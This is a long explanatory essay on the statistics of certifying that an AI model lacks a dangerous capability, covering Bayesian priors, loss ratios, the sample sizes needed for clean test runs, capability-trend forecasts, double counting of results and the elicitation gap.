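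The prior alone can therefore be enough to certify a model, and the tests that follow may make little difference. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends that the prior probability of a claim be lower than the posterior probability that counts as success. The optimistic prior would not meet this condition, without which a favourable prior could mask unfavourable results.

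### Priors that claim to know nothing

Requiring a "noninformative" prior, one meant to have little influence on the result, doesn't let a regulator avoid the argument when there are no successes. Winkler and colleagues show that the standard noninformative priors disagree in that case. For 60 failures, the uniform prior gives 95.6%, while the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is at least as defensible, gives 98.7%. As both Beta parameters shrink toward zero, a limit some statisticians regard as the purest form of ignorance, the posterior approaches certainty that the capability is absent.

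Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use their prior knowledge. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent had caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and using a prior based on that figure gives a 95% probability that the new agent's rate is below 0.11%. This prior is sensible if the new agent resembles the old one. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a new model resembles its predecessors, which is riskier when developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last.

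### How high the posterior has to be

A 95% requirement is only a convention. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) criticises the conventional error rates in clinical trials as arbitrary, partly because they don't account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a medical example in which patients live one year on the existing treatment and either four months or five years on a new one. A conventional test has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment, which would lose eight months of life, and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, even though that would lose four years. The expected loss is therefore a thirtieth of a year if the new treatment is worse and four-fifths of a year if it is better.

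A Bayesian can set the required probability of absence by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. The *loss ratio* L is the loss from releasing a model that has the capability, divided by the loss from needlessly delaying one that lacks it. Release has the lower expected loss when the odds that the capability is present are below 1/L, so the required probability of absence is L/(1 + L). A requirement of 95% implies that a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the requirement rises to 99%, which takes 89 straight failures under the uniform prior and 159 under the trend prior.

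By the same formula, 60 failures justify release under the uniform prior if a wrong release is up to about 22 times as bad as a delay. The limit is 2.8 under the trend prior and about 3,500 under the optimistic prior.

The FDA also wants the required posterior probability to reflect the consequences of a decision, and mentions 90%, 95% and 99% as reasonable levels of certainty where a device might cause death or serious disability. For AI, somebody would have to decide how many weeks of delay to accept to avoid a chance of a serious cyberattack, because statistics can't supply that number. A single loss ratio is also crude, since it treats models with 5.1% and 50% success rates as equally dangerous. A fuller analysis would let the loss increase with the success rate.

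### What a clean result can prove

Kaur applied this reasoning to AI safety tests in July 2026. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor that could benefit if developers decided they needed better tests. But the arithmetic is simple, and the sample sizes below are correct.

The paper is about harmful outputs in general, and a dangerous capability is one case. The difference matters because a model that refuses every request has a low rate of harmful outputs even if it has dangerous capabilities.

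Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful outputs at some rate p with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. Kaur uses half because a 50% improvement is the most common claim in safety reports. If n independent prompts produce no harmful outputs, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench and a rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so finding no harmful outputs divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. The evidence is weaker when the harm is rarer. At a rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, which is very weak evidence.

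Reversing the formula gives the number of clean prompts required for each kind of claim:

| Claim after a clean run | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

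Kaur illustrates the limit with a ceiling of 100,000 independent trials. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, observing no harm in that many trials can't halve the odds. Kaur says current evidence doesn't rule out a rate this low, but doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare. Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such dangers and rely on other evidence.

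To decide how much evidence is enough, Kaur uses the loss ratio L and the prior odds O0 that the model has the higher rate. The likelihood ratio of the clean result must be no larger than

τ = 1/(L × O0).

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the threshold τ is 0.01. The odds must then fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 trials at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

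Kaur describes 915 prompts as comfortably within reach of existing practice. That seems optimistic, because only one of the five test suites the paper names, SafetyBench, has that many, and it is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The rule is also as sensitive to the prior as the Beta calculation is. If the prior odds that the model has the higher rate are 9 to 1, the developer needs 1,351 trials instead of 915. If those odds are 1 to 100, τ equals 1 and the developer needs no trials.

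The number of trials required also depends on the choice to compare p with half of p. If the alternative were a model that never produces a harmful output, 459 trials would be enough instead of 915. In the running example, comparing a 5% success rate with 2.5% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.21 after 60 failures, and reaching τ = 0.01 takes 178 failures. Comparing 5% with zero takes only 90. A regulator who adopted Kaur's rule would have to specify both rates, or developers could choose the pair that made their results look best.

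Kaur concludes from the same formula that, at high enough harm rates, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. But a single harmful output is then also evidence of the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five in 520 prompts. Likewise, in the running example, one success in 60 favours a 2.5% success rate over a 5% one by a factor of 2.3.

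A clean run at any of these sample sizes does not support the stronger claim that the model cannot do the task under any method of elicitation. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio of a clean run for that claim at about 1, however long the run. One success that testers can reproduce, though, is very strong evidence against the claim.

### Getting more from each trial

The limit depends on how well a test separates the two hypotheses. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled testers that would elicit the harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the harm rate is 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much evidence a failed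 attack provides. The 90% and 10% are invented, and real figures would need to come from tests on reference models, including one known to have the capability.

Kaur also says that the limit would move if someone found a method for which the amount of testing needed rose more slowly as the harm became rarer. Statisticians already have such methods. *SCARCE* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages, each with a 10% chance of following from the one before. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling would take about a million samples by the paper's formula, compared with 4,000 for four stages of 1,000 samples each.

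In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to judge which partly written responses look more likely to end in the rare failure, and keep shifting the sampling budget toward them. They found this more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. The method needs some sign that an output is getting closer to the event, and a model that fails to get into the network at all may give none.

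### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur found that seven of the eight suites had the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. None had the 2,995 needed at a harm rate of 0.1%.

None of the suites had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance ranged from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench.

The audit mostly compares the suites' sizes, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. The audit's 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, so a clean run on them would give no evidence about dangerous abilities.

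In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur also found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. A regulator couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio from the other results, whatever prior it used.

### What a posterior adds, and what it costs

A posterior gives the probability people usually want, as well as predictions. The last column of the table of priors shows the chance that the model will take over the network at least once in another 60 attempts. Under the uniform prior, that chance is 50%, even though the model's rate is very probably below the legal limit. A confidence bound gives no such figure, because it doesn't assign probabilities to the rates below it.

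Researchers can also use a posterior in further calculations, where a cautious bound may mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Winkler and colleagues used the average of the posterior instead and got 5.3%. The bound gives too low a chance of illness because it deliberately sets the false-positive rate high.

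Developers face similar calculations when they combine evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole part required 99.3% confidence in each component. If confidence in one component were 95.6%, as in the running example, and confidence in each of the other six were 99.3%, confidence in the whole part would be only 92%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find 99.3% very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

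Another benefit is that the posterior stays valid when the evaluator uses earlier results to decide what to test next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, gave each prompt its own Beta prior and used the results so far to choose the next prompt. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading the runs evenly across prompts. The method had little advantage on a test of harmful requests where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt. It would probably also save few runs on a model that fails every prompt.

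Separate priors can also change the answer a lot. Suppose the developer makes ten attempts on each of six networks and uses an independent uniform prior for each. If all 60 attempts fail, each network still has a 57% chance of a success rate above 5%, because its estimate uses only its own ten failures. A prior that linked the networks would give a lower figure, but the developer would have to justify the link.

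The main drawback is that someone has to defend the prior, and a regulator has to decide whose prior to accept. In the table, two analysts with different priors got 74% and 99.97% from the same 60 failures, and neither made an arithmetic mistake.

Evaluators also need to justify their statistical model of the tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares three assessors with different Beta priors who watch a program pass test after test. If they assume that the tests are independent, their confidence keeps rising. A sceptic who allows for possible positive correlation between tests becomes more confident at first, but then less so, and in the limit loses all confidence in the claim. The sceptic's confidence falls because a very long run of passes starts to suggest that each test is just repeating the one before.

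## Can scaling trends and earlier models supply the prior?

The trend prior in the running example, Beta(4, 36), assumed that earlier models pointed to a success rate of about 10%. To justify that figure, the developer has to forecast the new model's general ability and convert the forecast into a success rate on the dangerous task. It also has to decide how many attempts the forecast should count as in the prior.

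### One scale for models and benchmarks

Most benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to establish a trend, because early models score near zero and later ones soon score near 100%. A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, usually with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

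score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score climbs around that point. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

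Although the fit uses no dates, the best models' capabilities rose in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year on the original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A developer can extend this line to forecast a later model's capabilities, or do the same with training compute in place of time.

That interval covers only the slope of the line. A forecast for one model must also allow for the scatter of models around the line and for errors in measuring them. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The uncertainty also grows as forecasts look further ahead. Ho and colleagues forecast that in three years models will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

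Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one extra point always means the same improvement. An index can still supply a prior if it predicts success rates. But Lewis's objection weakens the case for extending a straight-line trend, since the trend could have been curved with a different choice of benchmarks.

### From the index to a success rate

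Suppose the developer's previous model scored 148 on the index and the trend adds 15 points a year. A new model eight months later should score 158, and suppose the standard error of that forecast is two points. Several earlier models have attempted the same simulated network, and a logistic curve fitted to their results puts its difficulty at 169, with a slope of 0.2 per point. The new model's log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of its odds) are then

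0.2 × (158 − 169) = −2.2,

which is a success rate of 10%.

The two-point error in the index becomes 0.4 on the log-odds scale. If uncertainty about the curve adds an independent error of one third, the combined error is √(0.4² + 0.33²), or about 0.52. Near a success rate of 10%, each unit of log-odds is worth about 0.1 × 0.9, or nine percentage points, so the standard error of the success rate is about 4.7 points. A Beta distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s satisfies

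a + b = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1.

Here a + b is 40, and a mean of 10% makes a equal to 4, which gives Beta(4, 36).

The last step, converting the bell curve on the log-odds scale to a Beta distribution, also affects the answer. After 60 failures, the probability of absence is 74% with the Beta distribution but would be 56% if the analyst kept the bell curve, which puts less probability on success rates very close to zero. A handful of earlier models is too little data to determine which shape is right.

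The curve is also hardest to fit for the tasks that worry regulators most. If every earlier model failed a task, their results show that it was too hard for them, but not by how much. Ho and colleagues had this problem with the newest benchmarks, where most scores were on the flat bottom of the curve. They think their method somewhat overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. For a dangerous task, the same error would make the forecast success rate too low and the prior too favourable to the developer.

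A developer that never tested its earlier models on the task has to use a curve fitted to other tasks, such as the one in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's success from how long a task takes a human expert. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, which for GPT-5 is about two hours and 17 minutes.

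But such a curve describes an average over many tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. A forecast of 10% might likewise mean that the model reliably takes over one network in ten and never gets into the others. Beta(4, 36) would then be much too narrow a prior for a claim about one particular network.

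A prior can also draw on people's judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses structured rounds of estimates from human experts and language models to connect scores on hacking benchmarks to the factors that determine the risk of an attack. A regulator reviewing such a prior would have to examine those estimates as well as the benchmark data.

### Borrowing directly from earlier models

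A developer with a close predecessor could use that model's results instead of the index. Suppose the old model took over the network in 40 of 400 attempts. Counting those attempts at full weight gives a prior of roughly Beta(40, 360), and after the new model's 60 failures the probability of absence is still below 0.1%. The calculation treats the two models as having the same success rate, so the 400 old attempts outweigh the 60 new ones.

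A *power prior* discounts the old evidence by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. For counts of successes and failures, this multiplies both by that power. A power of one tenth turns 40 successes in 400 attempts into 4 in 40, which again gives Beta(4, 36).

Someone has to choose the discount, and that choice can determine whether the evidence appears to support absence. Halving the weight again, to Beta(2, 18), leaves the forecast at 10% but raises the probability of absence after 60 failures from 74% to 91%. A developer therefore benefits from arguing that its earlier models are a poor guide to the new one if they did well on the dangerous task, and a good guide if they did badly.

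A *hierarchical model* estimates the discount from the data. It treats each AI model's success rate as a draw from a shared distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from all the models together. If the earlier models performed alike, the spread is small and each estimate moves strongly toward the centre. If they differed, each estimate depends mostly on that model's own results. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such analyses, gave better-calibrated uncertainty estimates than conventional methods.

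Hong and colleagues used partial pooling to link the five tasks in their trial of novices doing laboratory work. They compared versions with and without the link by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and chose a linked one. A developer could run the same check, but with only three or four earlier models, they would have little data to leave out, and the estimated spread among those models would depend heavily on another prior. A simple hierarchical model also treats the earlier models as interchangeable, which is wrong for a series that steadily improves, so the analyst would have to add a trend.

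A *mixture prior* protects against a bad predecessor by giving some weight to an alternative, but the results shift weight to the alternative only if it predicts them better. Suppose the analyst puts 80% on Beta(40, 360) and 20% on the uniform prior. Sixty failures are unlikely under Beta(40, 360), so its weight falls to 41%, and the probability of absence is 57% instead of almost zero. If the first component is Beta(4, 36), its weight rises slightly, to 84%, because the uniform prior puts so much weight on high success rates that it makes 60 failures even less likely than Beta(4, 36) does.

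### A test of priors from public results

In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested priors taken from public evaluation counts. They used about 17.7 million responses to calculate an average success rate for each of 301 AI models, weighting every benchmark equally. Each average became the mean of a Beta prior with only as much weight as two attempts. They used these priors to predict how AI systems would do on new benchmarks, and updated the predictions after observing up to 31 results. The public test covered 79 system-benchmark pairs.

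The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The priors scored 0.253 before any results were observed, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. After 31 results, the score was 0.174.

The improvement came from the new results. Averaged over all stages, a prior centred on 50% for every system scored 0.1996, while the priors from public data scored 0.2003. Strengthening the public-data priors eventually worsened the average score, which was 0.229 at a weight of 32 imaginary attempts. Beta(4, 36) is even stronger, with a weight of 40.

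This result doesn't refute trend priors, because Ergun and colleagues used much cruder ones. Their priors ignored how hard each benchmark was and when each model came out. For 46 of the 79 pairs, they had no average for the particular model, so they used the overall average of about 51%. But the experiment shows that a prior built from millions of earlier results can be no better than one that uses none of them. A developer with a strong trend prior should have to show that it predicts better than a weak one.

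A weak prior isn't neutral either, because one with a low mean puts much of its probability on rates very close to zero. Beta(0.2, 1.8), for example, has a mean of 10% and a weight of two, and 60 failures then give a 99.7% probability of absence.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They backtested each method by fitting it to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. The best method predicted a general capability score from the release date and then a benchmark score from the capability score. Its typical error for the leading models was 8.2 percentage points. A version that used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, was off by 9.5 points. Predicting directly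 from compute gave an error of 11.9 points. These averages are noisy because few of the models were leaders when they came out.

If the developer in the running example used a standard error of 9.5 points instead of 4.7, the Beta formula would give a prior worth about nine attempts instead of 40. Sixty failures would then yield a probability of absence of about 97%, so the less certain forecast would let the claim pass a 95% requirement that it otherwise fails. An error of 9.5 points is probably too large here, because scores near the bottom of the S-curve have less room to vary. Backtests on tasks with low success rates would show how much less those scores vary.

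Elicitation can matter more than the trend. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the leading models would solve 54% of problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, with a simple set of tools, and 87% with the best available set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. A trend fitted to lightly elicited models would therefore give too low a prior for a model that an attacker elicits heavily. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from letting models do more computation while answering.

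Forecasts can also overestimate capability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated benchmark trends greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can score. If benchmark trends also overestimate what AI can do on real networks, a prior built on them would make a model look more dangerous than it is. The prior could still be accurate for the law in the running example, which concerns a simulated network.

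### Breaks in the trend

Extrapolating a straight line fails when the trend changes, as it has at least once. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a line fitted just before then would have predicted only about half the growth that followed. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

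Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish a single growth rate. The fourth measure, from a benchmark that gives a model five attempts at each coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

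The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. A computer can also check whether a model has taken over a simulated network, so the faster trend is probably the better guide for the running example. The faster trend may be the wrong guide for laboratory work in biology, where checking success is slower.

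The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date chosen. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over the eight months between the developer's old model and its new one, those rates imply growth by factors of 2.4, 3.6 and 6.7.

Part of the change came from the tests, because METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one. On the new set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The newest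 models influence an extrapolation the most, but their scores are the least reliable.

A single model can also improve much more than the trend predicts. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, uses Anthropic's chart of its own version of the index to estimate a gain of about eight points, compared with the two to three expected from the earlier trend. The analysis reports that Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depends on where the break in the trend is placed. Growth rises 1.86-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with a break at Opus 4.6. The blog's author had published a piece on the pace of AI development shortly before and admits to having "completely failed to anticipate this".

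In the running example, a jump of five points above the trend would put the new model at 163 instead of 158 and raise its success rate from 10% to 23%. If the forecast has a standard error of two points, the chance of a jump at least that large is less than 1%. The developer could use a larger standard error to allow for jumps, but too few have occurred to show how often they happen.

Informed forecasters have also missed changes in pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated roughly a doubling.

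### Why compute is a weak guide

A developer could base its prior on training compute, which also triggers the presumption in European law that a model has high-impact capabilities. But compute predicts capability well only while developers turn it into capability at a steady rate.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 about 15 months from now. A forecast based only on compute would wrongly predict that the later model is much weaker than the earlier one, when the two are equally capable.

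Some of the gains don't show up in *pretraining loss* either. Developers use this measure of how well a model predicts text to track progress in *pretraining*, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which has a stake in the measures regulators adopt, but the published figures support the point.

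*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 scored 137, below o3, even though its loss was clearly lower than either model's. Because a lower loss should mean a stronger model, a prior based on loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

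Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold at that level could miss capable models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. California's SB 53 uses that threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25.

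In the backtests by Pimpale and colleagues, compute predicted the benchmark scores of models in general better than release date did. Release date worked better for the leading models, probably because it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An index can rise steadily while success on a hard task stays near zero and then rises sharply. On the curve in the running example, a model at 148 on the index succeeds in 1.5% of attempts. A model released eight months later, at 158, succeeds in 10%, and one released eight months after that, at 168, succeeds in 45%. In 60 attempts each, the three models would average about one, six and 27 successes. The first model would have a 41% chance of failing all 60 attempts, in which case its developer might reasonably report that it had shown no sign of the ability.

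The effect is stronger on tasks with several steps. On a five-step task, increasing the success rate for each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate for the whole task from 0.24% to 17%.

An analyst can predict both cases with the right scaling curve or the results for each step. Earlier models' failure to complete the whole task is a poor basis for an optimistic prior, because it is consistent both with a model that is far from succeeding and with one that is a single generation away. Results for individual steps are more useful, since they can show improvement before any model completes the whole task.

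A developer could also cause a jump in capability that no curve fitted to earlier models would predict, for example by giving the new model a new kind of tool or training it specifically on intrusions. The trend prior therefore relies on a judgement that the new model was built in much the same way as the old ones.

### Which earlier models count

Every trend prior depends on a *reference class*, the set of earlier cases the analyst treats as comparable. The developer in the running example could use the best models from all companies, all its own models, or only its own models of the same size.

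A forecast based on earlier Opus models would have worked for Claude Opus 4.7 but failed badly for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic made both and announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Opus 4.7 landed on the earlier trend and cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models.

A prior based on a general capability index might underestimate a model's ability to break into a network if its developer concentrates on code, because the task draws heavily on programming. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified than their general capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

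The developer may also have evidence that the regulator lacks. thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Adding its unreleased models makes the faster pace look sustained. Both trends can be fair summaries of their data, but a developer that chooses what to disclose influences which one the regulator sees.

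### Counting the same results twice

Bayes' rule assumes that the prior doesn't already include the test results. Suppose the developer runs its 60 attempts, uses the failures to revise its forecast for the new model, and then updates the revised prior with the same 60 failures. Beta(4, 36) becomes Beta(4, 156) instead of Beta(4, 96), and the probability of absence rises from 74% to 96%, which meets a 95% requirement only because the developer counted the failures twice.

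In practice, the overlap is often harder to spot. A capability index may include a hacking benchmark that the developer also uses to forecast hacking ability. The developer may use the previous model's results to help estimate the trend, then use them again as a separate prior. Testers may make a few informal attempts, lower their expectations when those attempts fail, and then count the same attempts among the official 60.

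Researchers can reduce the problem. When Pimpale and colleagues built a capability score from several benchmarks, they left out the benchmark they were trying to predict. Ergun and colleagues removed the whole family of related benchmarks before calculating a prior for any one of them. They also removed questions whose wording exactly matched the test set, but caution that exact matching can't catch paraphrases or translations. A developer could date and register its prior before the first attempt, which would at least stop the new results from influencing it.

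A large number of attempts by a single predecessor can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Four hundred attempts give a precise estimate of that model's success rate, but no information about how much success rates vary from model to model, because for that purpose the predecessor is only one observation.

### The reply from defenders of trend priors

Defenders of trend-based priors can accept all of these problems and still object that leaving trends out is also an assumption. The uniform prior is the same for a small translation model as for the successor of a model that already succeeds 10% of the time, yet no evaluator believes the two are equally likely to take over the network.

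A frequentist test requires no prior, but the reliability of its certificates still depends on which models developers submit. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models, of which 80 have a success rate of 5% and 20 have a rate of 1%. The test with 60 attempts would certify about four of the first group and 11 of the second, so roughly one certificate in four would be false, even though the test passes a model with a 5% success rate less than 5% of the time, as designed. A regulator who knew from trends that most new models were over the threshold would have good reason to require more than 60 failures.

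The reply is a convincing argument for considering trends, but it doesn't justify the weight of 40 attempts in Beta(4, 36), and the work of Ergun and colleagues suggests that strong priors need particular care. A trend prior does have an advantage over an uninformative prior, because it gives a forecast that people can check. If a developer registers a forecast for each new model, a regulator can compare five years of forecasts with results and see whether the errors were as small as the developer said. That record would be most reliable for tasks that models sometimes complete. For a task that every model so far has failed, it could show only that the forecasts had not yet been wrong.

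## What do both calculations assume about the test?

Both calculations start from the success rate that the evaluators elicited. The rule concerns the rate that a determined user could reach, who may have better tools, a larger budget or more time. The *elicitation gap* is the amount by which the evaluators' rate falls short of that user's.

Suppose the rate measured in testing is a share e of the true rate. Dividing the upper bound by e gives a bound on the true rate, so if e is one half, 4.87% becomes about 9.7%. The claim made by the developer in the running example passes only if e is at least 97%. If e is one half, the developer must show that the measured rate is below 2.5%, which takes 119 straight failures instead of 59. If e is one tenth, it takes 598. If the test set-up makes success impossible, e is zero and no number of failures is enough.

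To estimate e, evaluators have to change the set-up and see how much the score changes, since extra attempts with the same set-up don't help.

### How much extra effort raises scores

Small settings can change a model's score a great deal. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, found a similar effect with a later model. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows the score rising from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort, and from 17.5% to 98.0%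 at low effort.

Extra tries within one attempt also raise scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models keep submitting answers to the same problem. This multiplied scores by 1.11 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The factor on the exam was 1.39 without feedback and 2.03 when models learned whether each answer was right. An intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so the higher figure may fit the running example better.

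| Change to the test | Score multiplied by | 4.87% bound becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9 | 14% |
| Similar change, GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 1.6 | 7.7% |
| Similar change, GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 5.6 | 27% |
| Repeated answers, Humanity's Last Exam | 1.71 | 8.3% |
| Repeated answers, FrontierMath | 1.11 | 5.4% |

The last column is only an illustration, partly because ARC-AGI-3 scores a model's efficiency relative to people rather than how often it succeeds. Still, even the smallest factor raises the bound above 5%.

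Better elicitation may multiply the success rate by more on tasks that models rarely complete than on the easier tasks where its effect was measured. For example, a better set-up less than doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, but multiplied its odds of success by 3.3. If better elicitation multiplies the odds by the same amount on a harder task, a success rate of 4.87% becomes 14.6%, three times as high.

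The computing budget can determine whether a model succeeds. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. No model completed the attack without a budget of at least 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With a limit of 10 million, all 60 attempts by any of those models would have failed, and the formula would still have given 4.87%.

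Evaluators often raise the budget until scores level off. METR (2026) points out that this becomes less useful when scores keep rising with the budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A model that never succeeds is harder to judge, because its score stays at zero even if it would succeed with a slightly larger budget. Partial progress is more informative, and evaluators can measure it on AISI's network by counting how many of the 32 milestones a model reaches.

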